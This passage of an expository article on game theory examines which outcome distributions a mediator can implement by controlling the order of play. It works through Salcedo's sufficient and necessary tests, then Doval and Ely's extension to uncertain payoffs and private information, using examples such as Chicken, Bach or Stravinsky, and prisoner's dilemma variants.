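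The set of correlated equilibria and the sequentially implementable set also differ in shape. According to *On the dimensions of correlated equilibrium polytopes of generic games* (2026), the correlated equilibria of a generic two-by-two game form either a single point or a solid made of two pyramids that share a triangular base. In Chicken they form the solid, whose five corners are the three Nash equilibria, a distribution that gives each driver 5.25, and one that gives each driver 3.6. Chicken's sequentially implementable set has four corners: both swerve, only player 1 swerves, only player 2 swerves, and the distribution with a crash probability of 5/9. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is for both players to confess, but the sequentially implementable set can be a solid.

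### Bach or Stravinsky

In this coordination game, two friends each choose one of two concerts. Both want to meet, but player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky. If they don't meet, each would rather be at his favorite concert.

| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1: Bach | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 3, 4 |

Let p and t be the probabilities that they meet at Bach and at Stravinsky, q the probability that each goes alone to his own favourite, and r the probability that each goes alone to the other's favourite. Player 1 obeys "Bach" if 4p + 2q₁ − q₂ ≥ 0. With a fair coin for the order, this holds for every target, and so does player 2's inequality for "Stravinsky". There is therefore no upper limit on q. In the other two inequalities, the friends have to be willing to go to the concert they like less:

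t ≥ 2r₁ + 4r₂ and p ≥ 4r₁ + 2r₂.

The mediator can find a suitable order if r is at most half of p, at most half of t, and at most a sixth of p + t. Correlated equilibrium requires r to be at most a quarter of p and of t, and q to be at most four times p and four times t.

The best payoff they can both get is 3.5 in either case. They get it by tossing a coin to choose the concert and going together, which needs no mediator during play. But the worst common payoff falls from 2.4 to 2, which they get when player 1 always goes to Bach and player 2 to Stravinsky, although each would rather join the other. If player 1 switches to Stravinsky, he gets 3 when he moves second, but when he moves first the mediator sends player 2 to Bach and player 1 gets 0. Switching gives him 1.5 on average, which is less than 2, so he stays with Bach.

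Player 2 would not go to Bach if he knew that player 1 was at Stravinsky. The mediator can make this threat credible with the kind of lottery that works in chicken, for example by sending both friends to Bach 1% of the time and both to Stravinsky another 1%. Player 2 then takes the recommendation "Bach" as a sign that player 1 will be there.

The table compares the three games, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 in the prisoner's dilemma. The ranges show the worst and best payoffs that both players can get together. The shares show the fraction, by volume, of all distributions over the four cells that each set covers.

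| Game | Correlated: payoff range | Sequential: payoff range | Correlated: share | Sequential: share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 only | 1 to 3 | 0% | 25% |
| Chicken | 3.6 to 5.25 | 2 to 6 | 14% | 56% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.4 to 3.5 | 2 to 3.5 | 10% | 18% |

In all three games, a player's worst payoff under sequential play equals the most he can guarantee himself with a single action. In Bach or Stravinsky, a designer who wants to help both friends gains nothing from controlling the order of play. But an analyst who doesn't know the order must allow for more outcomes, including one where the friends never meet even though both want to.

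### Tied payoffs

Ties are common because people who write payoff tables tend to choose round numbers, though ties would have probability zero if payoffs were drawn from a continuous distribution. Many versions of Bach or Stravinsky give both players zero when they go to different concerts, and matching pennies uses only the payoffs 1 and −1.

When no action is strictly dominated, the Nash test is enough for any payoff table, including those with ties. Under this test, every distribution over the four cells of matching pennies is sequentially implementable, whereas the only correlated equilibrium gives each cell probability 1/4. The mediator always visits the intended loser first. If the loser switches to the other side of his coin, the mediator tells the winner to switch too, so the loser still loses. The winner is willing to obey in either case because obeying makes him win.

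When an action is absolutely dominated, ties can make more than one outcome implementable. In the original game with U and D, player 1 always chooses U, and player 2 then chooses R because it gives him 3 instead of 2. If L also gave him 3 against U, he would be indifferent, and every lottery over (U, L) and (U, R) would be implementable without any threat.

A tie between the best payoff from one action and the worst payoff from another has a larger effect. Player 1 in that game gets 2 from (D, L) and 3 from (U, R). Raising the 2 to 2.99 leaves (U, R) as the only implementable outcome. Raising it to 3 creates a tie, so D is no longer absolutely dominated. If player 1 moves first and player 2 observes the move, player 2 answers U with R and D with L, so player 1 gets 3 either way and is willing to choose D.

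The mediator can then use D as a threat. With a small probability, the mediator lets player 1 move first and recommends D. Otherwise the mediator visits player 2 first and recommends L, and if player 2 chooses R instead, recommends D to player 1. Player 1 cannot tell whether he is moving first or player 2 has already chosen R, so he is willing to obey. Player 2 therefore chooses L, and (U, L) occurs with a probability as close to one as the designer likes. But player 1 is indifferent between U and D whenever D is recommended, so if the designer has even slightly overestimated his payoff from (D, L), the threat fails and player 2 chooses R.

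## Testing larger games: a sufficient test, a necessary test and the gap

When players have more than two actions each, absolute dominance no longer determines which targets a designer can reach. Salcedo gives two tests for these games. Passing the first is sufficient for a target to be sequentially implementable, and passing the second is necessary. Both tests use the inequalities of the Nash test and differ only in the punishments they allow.

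Salcedo's main example puts a prisoner's dilemma in the middle of a larger table. The number k is at least 2.

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: C | Player 2: D | Player 2: R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1: T | 3, 0 | 0, k | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1: C | k, 0 | 6, 6 | 2, 9 | k, 0 |
| Player 1: D | 0, 0 | 9, 2 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 0, 3 | 0, k | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

If C and D were the only actions, both suspects would always confess, because a suspect gains 3 by confessing after the other stays silent and loses only 1 by confessing first and provoking a confession. The outer actions T, B, L and R allow harsher punishments. If player 1 confesses and player 2 answers with L or R, player 1 gets 0 instead of 5. When a fair coin decides the order, confessing then gives him (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5 on average, compared with 6 for silence. Mutual silence therefore passes the Nash test, as it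 does whenever the probability that player 1 goes first is between 1/3 and 2/3.

It is less clear that anyone would carry out these punishments. Each outer action yields 3 against one action and 0 against all others. T yields 3 against L, L against B, B against R, and R against T. Silence yields at least 2 against every action.

Because of this cycle, neither player plays an outer action on path in any equilibrium. Player 1 is willing to play T only if player 2 plays L at least 2/3 of the time that player 1 plays T, since otherwise he would do better with C. So the cell (T, L) has at least 2/3 of T's probability. But player 2 is willing to play L only if at least 2/3 of L's probability falls on (B, L), which leaves at most 1/3 for (T, L). T is therefore at most half as likely as L. In the same way, L is at most half as likely as B, B at most half as likely as R, and R at most half as likely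 as T. Together, these bounds imply that the probability of T is at most 1/16 of itself, so it is zero, and so are the probabilities of L, B and R.

The outer actions can therefore matter only as threats.

### The sufficient test

As before, a threat is safe if it is a best reply (that is, not strictly dominated) or if it occurs on path in some sequentially implementable distribution. Actions that occur on path are harder to find because the definition is circular. An action may occur on path only because other threats support it, and those threats may need to occur on path in some such distribution to be safe.

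Salcedo breaks the circle by starting with every action and discarding the ones that cannot be supported:

1. List each player's best replies. These remain available as threats throughout.
2. Allow all actions as threats.
3. Find every action that has positive probability in at least one interdependent-choice equilibrium with the allowed threats.
4. Allow only the actions found in step 3 and the best replies from step 1 as threats. Repeat step 3 until no more actions drop out.
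5. Test the target with the threats that remain.

Step 3 is a linear programme, like the Nash test, because the allowed threats, and therefore w₁(x′), are fixed during each round. If the designer instead allowed only the threats that occur in the target, w₁(x′) would change whenever an action's probability reached zero, and the problem would no longer be linear.

Each round needs only one programme. The incentive inequalities still hold if we multiply all the weights by the same positive number, so we can drop the requirement that the weights sum to one. For each action, we then add a variable that is at most 1 and at most the action's total weight, and maximize the sum of these variables. At the optimum, the variable is 1 for every action that can occur and 0 for every action that cannot.

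The procedure always stops because an action that drops out never returns. Allowing fewer threats can only make deviations more attractive, so each round's equilibria are a subset of the previous round's. Every round except the last removes at least one action. Each player always keeps at least one, because the simultaneous game has a Nash equilibrium, which needs no threats and so survives every round. Two players with ten actions each can lose at most 18 actions in total, so the designer solves at most 19 programmes.

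Starting with all the actions matters because two actions may each be possible only when the other is available as a threat. A designer who started from a short list and added actions one at a time might never find such a pair. The procedure finds the largest set of actions that support one another in this way. Salcedo compares it to Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's method for repeated games, which also repeatedly shrinks a set until it supports itself. Their method tracks a set of payoff vectors, which may have a complicated shape, while his needs only a list of actions.

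The test is sufficient because a single equilibrium distribution includes all the surviving actions on path. The mediator can make threats to play these actions credible by running that distribution's game with a small probability. The remaining threats are credible because they are best replies. As before, reaching a two-player target exactly may require a mediator who can make mistakes.

### Cooperation with threats that nobody ever carries out

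When k is 2, every action in the four-by-four game is a best reply to some belief about the other player's action. For player 1, T is the best reply to L, B to R, and D to C or D. C is the best reply if player 1 thinks L and R are equally likely, because it then yields 2, while T and B each yield 1.5 and D yields 0. The same reasoning applies to player 2's actions. All actions are therefore available as threats, and mutual silence passes the sufficient test.

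The mediator can arrange this without making any mistakes himself. He flips a fair coin to decide who moves first and recommends C to each suspect. If player 2 moves first and does anything other than C, the mediator recommends T to player 1. If player 1 moves first and does anything other than C, the mediator recommends L to player 2. Player 1 obeys "T" if he believes that player 2 chose L by mistake, and player 2 obeys "L" if he believes that player 1 chose B by mistake. A single sequence of trembles supports both beliefs if L is player 2's most likely mistake and B is player 1's. Salcedo describes the same beliefs but gives the punishments as T and R, which must be a slip, since R is a best reply to T and not to B.

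When the outer threats are available, the designer can reach every lottery over the four central cells. For example, he can get player 1 to stay silent while player 2 confesses, which gives them payoffs of 2 and 9 respectively. The mediator visits player 1 first, and player 1 obeys because confessing would give him 0.

Salcedo reports that the procedure ends with only (D, D) when k is 2, but this does not follow from his definition. In the first round, the outer actions drop out because they never occur on path, and C and D remain because mutual silence is an interdependent-choice equilibrium. In the second round, all four outer actions are still allowed as threats because they are best replies, so nothing changes and the procedure ends with C and D for both players. It ends with D alone only if we leave out the best replies in step 4. They have to be added because mutual silence depends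 on threats that never occur on path in any equilibrium.

The punishment relies on an implausible belief. When player 1 hears "T", he must believe that player 2 chose L with probability at least 2/3, or he would rather play C. But player 2 had no reason to choose L, which could give him at most 3, when obeying gave him 6. He had a reason to choose D, which would have given him 9 if he had moved second. If player 1 thinks that player 2 chose D, he will answer with D. Player 2 will then expect (5 + 9)/2 = 7 from confessing, so he will confess.

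Sequential equilibrium allows player 1 to believe that the pointless mistake caused the deviation. *Forward induction* would rule out this belief, because it requires players to explain a deviation as a rational choice where they can. *Proper equilibrium* also rules it out in this mechanism, because it makes mistakes much rarer when they do more harm to the player who makes them. A designer who relies on the sufficient test should therefore check whether his players would hold the beliefs behind each threat.

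### When the outer actions are strictly dominated

Now suppose k is 5. Against every fixed action of player 2, C gives player 1 a higher payoff than T or B, and C likewise gives player 2 a higher payoff than L or R. The only best replies are C and D.

In the first round, all actions are allowed as threats, so mutual silence passes and C and D survive. The outer actions drop out as before, but this time they are not best replies, so the second round does not allow them as threats. The harshest punishment for confessing is now D, which leaves the deviator with 5. Only the prisoner's dilemma in the middle of the table remains, and in that game both suspects always confess, so C drops out too. The third round changes nothing, and only (D, D) passes.

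Failing the sufficient test does not prove that mutual silence is impossible. T is strictly dominated, but so is silence in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Player 1 might be willing to play T if he thought he was moving first and that player 2 would answer with L. Ruling out a target requires a test that accounts for such reactions.

### Letting players disagree about mistakes

The necessary test comes from a weaker equilibrium concept, *quasi-sequential equilibrium*. It keeps sequential rationality and derives beliefs from small mistakes, or trembles, but each player may have his own sequence of trembles. Players agree about one another's strategies but may disagree about which deviations are more likely. For instance, two people who hear the same bell in the game of chicken could draw opposite conclusions about what player 1 did, which sequential equilibrium does not allow.

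Salcedo called this concept perfect Bayesian equilibrium in the first version of his paper and later renamed it. The new name avoids confusion with the many other definitions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, some of which restrict beliefs less.

He also argues that the concept may be more realistic than sequential equilibrium. Players usually come to agree about what to expect by talking or by having played similar games before. But they can't learn from experience about events that never happen, and planning for every such event would take a lot of effort. So it may be reasonable to assume that players expect one another to act rationally in future, without assuming that they agree about why something unexpected happened.

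This is a good reason for an analyst to consider the concept. It is less reassuring for a designer, who would have to know that the players disagree in the particular way that supports his threats, and hope that they never compare their views.

### Which threats survive disagreement

A player who hears an unexpected recommendation must consider two possibilities. The other player may already have moved, in which case he may have chosen any action by mistake. Or he may be about to move, in which case he may react, but only with an action he is willing to take.

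An action is *forward-looking counterfactually rationalizable*, relative to a set of permitted reactions, if it is a best choice for some probability μ that the other player has already moved, some belief about what he did if he has, and some conjecture about how he would react within the permitted set if he has not. We start by permitting every action, remove those that are never a best choice, and repeat with the smaller set until no more can be removed. The remaining actions include every best reply, since μ can be 1, and every counterfactually rationalizable action, since μ can be 0.

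Salcedo proves that a distribution comes from a quasi-sequential equilibrium of some extensive-form mechanism exactly when it is an interdependent-choice equilibrium with these actions as threats. In one direction, whenever a player takes an action in a quasi-sequential equilibrium, on path or off, splitting his information set as in the proof for the Nash test gives a value for μ and a conjecture that make the action a best choice. The set of all actions taken therefore survives the procedure. In the other direction, the mediator can add off-path branches that justify each surviving threat, because the players need not agree on which branch they are in.

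Every sequential equilibrium is also quasi-sequential, so a target that fails this test is not sequentially implementable.

We can also run the test with ordinary strict dominance. To check an action x of player 1, we write a smaller table of his payoffs. Each action of player 2 that has already dropped out keeps its own column, with the usual payoffs. All the actions that are still permitted share a single column, which contains x's best payoff against any of them and each alternative's worst payoff against any of them. Then x drops out exactly when some mixture of the alternatives strictly dominates it in this table.

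In the first round, no actions have dropped out yet, so the table has only the shared column, and an action drops out only if it is absolutely dominated. If a game has no absolutely dominated actions, the procedure therefore stops immediately, and the necessary test rules out nothing that the Nash test doesn't. This is true of most games of interest, and Salcedo takes it as a sign that requiring credible threats makes little difference.

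Salcedo's dominance condition, as printed, is too strict because it uses the worst payoff of the mixture as a whole instead of the average of each action's worst payoff. With k equal to 5, a mixture of C with probability 5/8 and D with probability 3/8 guarantees 3.125 against any fixed action, more than the 3 that T can yield, so the printed condition would remove T. But a player who moves first cannot count on hiding which action he drew. If player 2 sees C he can answer with D, and if he sees D he can answer with L, so the mixture guarantees only (5/8) × 2 + (3/8) × 0 = 1.25. The smaller table in Salcedo's proof uses the separate worst payoffs and keeps T, as his example requires.

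### Why agreement rules out cooperation

With k equal to 5, the four-by-four game has no absolutely dominated actions. T can yield 3, and no other action guarantees more than 2. Mutual silence therefore passes the necessary test, although it failed the sufficient one.

To find out which test gives the right answer, suppose player 1 hears "T". Let q be the probability that he is moving first and that player 2 would answer T with L, and let r be the probability that player 2 has already played L. T then yields 3q + 3r. C yields 5 if player 2 has already played L and at least 2 in every other case, so it yields at least 5r + 2(1 − r) = 2 + 3r. Player 1 is willing to play T only if

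3q + 3r ≥ 2 + 3r, which means q ≥ 2/3.

So he must be at least two-thirds sure that he is moving first and that L will follow. The same calculation applies to the other outer actions. Player 2 will play L only if he is at least two-thirds sure that he is moving first and that B will follow. Player 1 will play B only if he is equally sure that he is moving first and that R will follow, and player 2 will play R only if he is equally sure that he is moving first and that T will follow.

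A quasi-sequential equilibrium can satisfy all four requirements. Suppose each player believes that if the mediator recommends an outer action by mistake, the mediator does so to that player first. Then player 1 thinks he is first if he hears "T", and player 2 thinks he is first if he hears "L". The players are like the two suspects who were each certain of being the more notorious, except that the players disagree only about events that never happen.

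In a sequential equilibrium, the players cannot disagree in this way, because their beliefs come from the same trembles. Suppose we weight each occasion on which a player's strategy calls for an outer action, and he plays it, by its tiny probability under those trembles. On at least two thirds of the weighted total, the player must be moving first, with another outer action to follow. But each of these occasions is matched by another, equally likely in the limit, on which the other player takes an outer action and moves second. These first moves can therefore make up at most half of the total, which is less than the required two thirds. So nobody is willing to play an outer action anywhere in the game, the punishments are not credible, and (D, D) is the only sequentially implementable outcome.

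The same is true for every k above 3. When player 1 obeys "T" instead of playing C, he gains at most 1 if he moves first and L follows, loses k if player 2 has already played R, and also loses in every other case. So "T, then L" must be at least k times as likely as "R, then T". Similar comparisons for the other three actions complete a cycle, so "T, then L" would have to be at least k⁴ times as likely as itself.

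| Value of k | Outer actions | Sufficient test passes | Sequentially implementable | Necessary test passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 3 | Best replies | Every lottery over the central cells | Every lottery over the central cells | Every lottery over the central cells |
| Above 3 | Strictly dominated | Only (D, D) | Only (D, D) | Every lottery over the central cells |

The sufficient test gives the correct answer in both rows, but the necessary test is too permissive in the second. A designer who wants mutual silence has to know k fairly precisely if it is near 3, because his threats work at k = 2.99 but fail at k = 3.01.

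### A target that the sufficient test misses

The sufficient test can also be wrong. It fails a target in the game below that a designer can in fact reach.

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R | Player 2: Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1: U | 8, 2 | 8, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: M | 7, 2 | 2, 3 | 7, 0 |
| Player 1: N | 6, 1 | 0, 0 | 6, 0 |

The target is (U, L). Player 2 would rather play R against U, and only N punishes R. But M strictly dominates N, so N is not a best reply. N also never occurs on path, because player 2 never chooses Z, and against L or R player 1 can get 8 from U. The sufficient test removes Z in the first round, M and N in the second, and L in the third. M remains available as a threat because it is the best reply to Z, but it does not help, since R yields 3 against M as well, and only (U, R) passes.

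To reach (U, L), the mediator visits player 2 first and lets him choose an action or wait. If player 2 chooses L, the mediator recommends U to player 1. If he does anything else, the mediator recommends N. If player 2 waited, the mediator returns to him and recommends L if player 1 obeyed and R otherwise.

When player 1 hears "N", he knows that player 2 has made a mistake but not which one. Suppose that waiting and choosing Z are equally likely mistakes, and that choosing R is much rarer. Player 1's payoffs are then as follows.

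| Player 1's choice | If player 2 waited | If player 2 chose Z | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| M | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |
| N | 6 | 6 | 6 |

He would choose U if he knew that player 2 had waited, and M if he knew that player 2 had chosen Z. Because he doesn't know, he chooses N. Player 2 then gets 2 from L, 1 from waiting, and 0 from R or Z, so he plays L. Player 2 is also willing to obey when the mediator returns to him after a wait, since L is his best reply to N, and R is his best reply to U and M.

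Both players' beliefs come from the same trembles, so this is a sequential equilibrium, and it produces (U, L) with certainty. The two mistakes need not be equally likely, because N remains player 1's best choice as long as he assigns waiting a probability between 1/5 and 3/4.

(U, L) passes the necessary test, as it must. Once Z is removed, the smaller table for N has the same numbers as the two middle columns above, and no mixture of U and M gives more than 6 in both columns.

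Salcedo says there are more complicated examples of this kind, in which some targets need threats that are neither best replies nor ever played on path. He makes this claim for proper equilibrium but gives no example. He concludes that the condition in his first test is "not sufficient", but he has just proved that it is sufficient. Such examples show that it is not *necessary*. He also says that some set of threats gives exactly the sequentially implementable distributions, but that the conditions defining that set are intractable.

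### What remains open

The two tests can disagree only when an action is strictly dominated, like T when k is 5 or N in the three-by-three game. If a target passes the necessary test but fails the sufficient one, the designer can use the same method as in those two examples. He picks the threat he needs, writes down what the punisher would have to believe, and checks whether a single sequence of trembles can produce all the required beliefs.

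No later work appears to have replaced this search with a general test. Salcedo's November 2021 CV lists the project as *Interdependent Choices*, with a revision requested by the *Journal of Economic Theory*. His EconPapers page, last updated in March 2023, shows no published version, although it also omits another article that his CV lists as published. Doval and Ely give a complete answer for a broader class of problems, but they use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, so their result does not determine which targets between the two tests are sequentially implementable.

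## Adding uncertain payoffs and private information

The tests so far assume that everyone knows the payoffs. But a suspect may not know how good a deal the prosecutor can offer, and his accomplice may know more than he does. Doval and Ely therefore let the payoffs depend on an unknown *state*, and let the designer choose both when the players move and what they learn about the state.

### States and plans

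In their *base game*, each player has finitely many actions, and there are finitely many states θ, each with a prior probability. Player i's payoff uᵢ(a, θ) depends on the action profile a and the state. An outcome is now a state together with an action profile. For example, a target might be that both suspects stay silent if the deal is ordinary and confess if it is generous. The designer can't change how likely the states are, so every target must give each state its prior probability.

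An admissible game starts with chance drawing the state. The *information structure* specifies what each player learns about it. After that, the admissibility conditions for known payoffs still apply, so each player knowingly chooses his own action from his full set of actions.

Doval and Ely then reduce all these games to one kind, the *canonical extensive form*. An early abstract of their paper, in the American Economic Association's *Information Design and Market Design* (2018), describes it as a randomization device that selects the order of moves, privately recommends actions, and can base later recommendations on earlier actions. This is the mediated game with a state added. The mediator may know the state and use it in choosing both the order and the recommendations.

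An equilibrium is *obedient* if every player follows his recommendations. Their main result is that any outcome distribution that arises in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of some admissible game also arises in an obedient perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a canonical form. Therefore, if no such obedient equilibrium produces a given distribution, no perfect Bayesian equilibrium of any admissible game does, whatever the information structure.

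For Nash equilibrium with two players, the incentive inequalities need only small changes. The weights m₁ and m₂ and the worst payoff w₁ now depend on the state as well. If player 1 knows nothing about the state, he follows the recommendation x rather than switch to x′ if

Σ { m₁(x, y, θ) · [u₁(x, y, θ) − w₁(x′, θ)] + m₂(x, y, θ) · [u₁(x, y, θ) − u₁(x′, y, θ)] } ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over player 2's actions and over the states. The weights for each state must add up to its prior probability. The problem is still a linear programme. A player who knows the state has a separate inequality for each state, so he is harder to satisfy.

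### What information can do without timing

To see what control of the order adds, we need to know what a designer can achieve when everyone moves at once. Bergemann and Morris (2013), in *The Comparison of Information Structures in Games*, answer this with *Bayes correlated equilibrium*. It is a joint distribution over states and action profiles in which every player wants to follow a private recommendation that may depend on the state. Let π(x, y, θ) be the probability of each outcome. If player 1 has no information of his own, his inequality is

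Σ π(x, y, θ) · [u₁(x, y, θ) − u₁(x′, y, θ)] ≥ 0.

Nobody can react to a deviation here, so the worst payoff w₁ drops out of the inequality and the order of play doesn't matter. With only one state, this condition defines Aumann's correlated equilibrium. If the players start with private signals, the inequality must hold for every combination of signal and recommendation. Giving the players more initial information therefore adds constraints, which can shrink the set of reachable outcome distributions but never enlarge it.

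As with known payoffs, every distribution that passes this simultaneous-move test also satisfies the inequalities for sequential play.

### Two suspects who don't know the deal

The following example uses Doval and Ely's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, except that the reward for confessing alone depends on which of two deals is available from the prosecutor. The deals are equally likely, and only the lawyer knows which one is available.

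| A suspect's payoff | Ordinary deal | Generous deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both stay silent | 5 | 5 |
| He confesses alone | 7 | 12 |
| He stays silent alone | −10 | −10 |
| Both confess | 0 | 0 |

The target is that both always stay silent. Start with simultaneous play. Let c be the probability that both stay silent under the ordinary deal, d the probability that both stay silent under the generous one, and s₁ the probability that only player 1 stays silent. Player 1 obeys "stay silent" if

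−2c − 7d − 10s₁ ≥ 0.

Probabilities can't be negative, so all three must be zero. Player 2's inequality is the same, with s₂ in place of s₁. Both suspects confess, whatever the lawyer tells them about the deal.

Now suppose the lawyer runs his usual mediated game, with a fair coin for the order. Each combination of deal and position has probability 1/4. A suspect who confesses gets 0 if he goes first, and 7 or 12 if he goes second. His inequality for "stay silent" is

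¼(5 − 0) + ¼(5 − 7) + ¼(5 − 0) + ¼(5 − 12) = ¼ ≥ 0.

Confessing gives him 4.75 on average and silence gives him 5, so he stays silent. The same calculation applies to his accomplice.

As with known payoffs, a suspect told to confess is willing to do so whatever he believes, so the arrangement is a sequential equilibrium as well as a perfect Bayesian one.

Timing alone would not have been enough either. If both suspects know that the deal is generous, they both confess, because a suspect gains 7 by confessing safely and loses only 5 by provoking the other to confess.

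| | Everyone moves at once | Lawyer controls the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspects know the deal | Never silent | Silent under the ordinary deal |
| Suspects don't know the deal | Never silent | Always silent |

The lawyer can also use information selectively. If the generous deal has probability h, the average gain from confessing safely is 2 + 5h, which exceeds the loss of 5 when h is above 0.6. Suppose h is 0.8. Adding the two suspects' inequalities gives 3c − 2d − 10(s₁ + s₂) ≥ 0, and c is at most 0.2, so d is at most 0.3. The lawyer reaches that limit by recommending silence whenever the deal is ordinary and three eighths of the time when it is generous. A suspect who hears "stay silent" then thinks the deal is generous with probability 0.6 and is just willing to obey. Both suspects stay silent half the time, whereas they would never do so if the lawyer knew no more than they did.

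### When one suspect knows the deal

Return to equally likely deals, and suppose that player 1 has found out which deal is on offer while player 2 has not. Let p be the probability that player 1 goes first under the ordinary deal, and q the probability that he does so under the generous one. For both to stay silent always, player 1 needs

5p ≥ 2(1 − p) and 5q ≥ 7(1 − q),

so p must be at least 2/7 and q at least 7/12. Player 2 can't tell the deals apart, so he has one inequality, which simplifies to

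7p + 12q ≤ 10.

With p = 1/3 and q = 3/5, all three hold. Player 1 expects 4.67 from confessing under the ordinary deal and 4.80 under the generous one, and player 2 expects 4.77. The order has to depend on the deal, because if p and q were equal, player 1 would need them to be at least 7/12 (about 0.58) and player 2 would need them to be at most 10/19 (about 0.53).

This is a problem for a lawyer who doesn't know the deal. If the lawyer asks player 1, player 1 can claim that a generous deal is ordinary. Player 1 then goes second with probability 2/3 and gets 8 on average by confessing. To prevent this, every answer must put player 1 first with probability at least 7/12, but then player 2 confesses. No other admissible game solves the problem if only player 1 has access to the state, because under a generous deal he can always act as he would under an ordinary one until it is time to choose,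 and then confess.

The analyst doesn't need to worry about how a mediator would learn the deal, since the deal and the order may be linked without one. For example, a prosecutor with a generous offer might have her own reasons to visit the better-informed suspect first. The 2018 abstract mentions an extension to players with private information, but anyone applying such a result to a real mediator must check what the mediator can observe and what he would have to ask.

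### Beliefs after a deviation

Beliefs after a deviation made no difference in the interrogation example. When they do matter, Doval and Ely require them to satisfy "Bayes' rule where possible", which they define using a *conditional probability system*. For every event, even one that should never happen, this system gives a probability distribution over complete strategy profiles conditional on that event. Each profile includes a strategy for chance.

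On a finite set, such a system is equivalent to ranking the profiles in layers. The top layer contains the profiles that have positive probability in equilibrium. Each layer is infinitely more likely than the one below it, and profiles within a layer have ordinary probabilities. After a surprise, a player finds the highest layer containing a profile that could explain what he has seen, and applies Bayes' rule there. Under the chain rule, he changes the odds between two explanations only if he learns something that distinguishes them.

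Sequential equilibrium also produces a ranking of this kind, because trembles of size ε become infinitely more likely than trembles of size ε² as ε shrinks. But its trembles are independent, so a player's mistake can't be correlated with a chance move he did not observe or with another player's mistake. A conditional probability system allows both kinds of correlation.

In an example from Doval and Ely, chance moves "across" with probability q and "down" with probability 1 − q. After player 1 deviates, players 2 and 3 reverse these probabilities, assigning 1 − q to "across" and q to "down". To check that player 2's beliefs are allowed, Doval and Ely start from the event that someone has deviated. Given that event, play is certain to reach player 2's information set, so by the chain rule the reversed probabilities are the same there.

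Suppose q is 0.9 and player 1 had not seen the chance move. With independent trembles, he deviates with the same small probability ε in both cases. The two explanations then have probabilities 0.9ε and 0.1ε, so the probability of "across" stays at 0.9. If his mistake may be correlated with the chance move, the probabilities can instead be 0.1ε and 0.9ε. Similarly, a suspect whose accomplice unexpectedly confessed could become almost sure that the deal was generous, even though the accomplice knew nothing about it.

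Like quasi-sequential equilibrium, this permissive rule suits an analyst better than a designer. Milchtaich (2023) proposes a much stricter standard, *agnostic sequential equilibrium*. In games with perfect recall, it requires the strategies to form a sequential equilibrium under every consistent system of beliefs, not just one chosen arbitrarily. The suspects' arrangement meets this standard because confession is optimal after any deviation, whatever the suspects believe.

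### Drawing everything at the start

Theorem S1 in Doval and Ely's supplement, which lets us assume that chance moves only once and players never randomize, also covers uncertain payoffs. The mediator can write down the whole plan before anyone moves, including whom to visit first and what to recommend after each possible deviation. The difficult part of the proof concerns beliefs.

Suppose player 1 goes left or right at random in the original game, and makes a second choice if he goes left. In the new game, chance tells him in advance which complete strategy to follow. He may now reach the second choice because he was told to go left, or because he was told to go right and went left by mistake. He knows which instruction he received, so his single information set at the second choice in the original game becomes two.

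Doval and Ely give him the original beliefs at both, so the action that was optimal before is still optimal. They then fit all these beliefs into one conditional probability system by ranking some of the new information sets as infinitely less likely than others, which is possible because the sets of profiles in question don't overlap.

Chance's probability-zero moves must also be kept, because a player may have been willing to punish only because they could attribute a surprise to chance. Since chance now moves only at the start, its mistakes must also happen there. This settles whether players in their model may blame the mediator.

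### Threats that a rare state makes credible

With a single state, Doval and Ely's model addresses the same problem as Salcedo's. Adding states can make an otherwise empty threat credible. In the earlier game with actions U and D, player 1 always prefers U, so he can't deter player 2 from choosing R by threatening to play D. Now suppose a second state occurs with small probability δ. In that state, player 1 gets 5 from D and 0 from U, while player 2's payoffs stay the same. Only the mediator knows the state.

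The mediator visits player 2 first and always recommends L. The mediator then recommends U to player 1 if the state is usual and player 2 obeyed, and D otherwise. Player 1 expects player 2 to obey, so he infers from a recommendation of D that the state is rare, and plays D. Player 2 therefore gets 0 if he chooses R. If he chooses L, he gets 2 in the usual state and 1 in the rare one. So he chooses L, and (U, L) occurs whenever the state is usual.

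In equilibrium this works for any positive δ. With real players, δ has to be large enough relative to the rate of ordinary mistakes. Suppose player 2 chooses R by accident with probability η. Player 1 gains 5 from obeying "D" in the rare state and loses 2 from obeying it after an accident in the usual state, so he obeys if 5δ ≥ 2(1 − δ)η. This means accidents can be at most about two and a half times as common as the rare state. If player 1 can see the state, the threat fails.

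D is usable here because player 1 takes it on path. Doval and Ely generalize this idea into a procedure for finding safe threats. It works like Salcedo's sufficient test, with *coordinated equilibrium* in place of interdependent-choice equilibrium, but it doesn't automatically keep best replies. A coordinated equilibrium is *self-contained* if its plans recommend only actions that survive this procedure, both on path and in punishments. As before, the mediator mixes in other plans with a small probability so that every surviving action occurs on path.

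The mixing is harder when the state is uncertain, because the extra plans may give some states more probability than the prior does, and the mediator can't change the prior. If the prior gives a state probability 0.50 and the extra plans give it 0.52, Doval and Ely combine them in equal shares with other plans that give it 0.48. Such plans always exist, because in each state the players could follow a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, which doesn't rely on threats.

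This procedure is more cautious than Salcedo's because it can discard best replies. In the four-by-four game with k equal to 2, it leaves only mutual confession, although a sequential equilibrium can produce mutual silence. But that equilibrium relies on players explaining a deviation as a pointless mistake, so a designer may prefer the cautious answer.

When k is above 3, perfect Bayesian equilibrium gives the same answer as sequential equilibrium in that game. The argument against mutual silence requires players to agree about which deviations are more likely, but it doesn't require mistakes to be independent. Players who share a conditional probability system do agree about this, so only mutual confession remains. In other games, sequential equilibrium might still rule out a distribution that Doval and Ely's rule for beliefs allows.

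### Work since 2020

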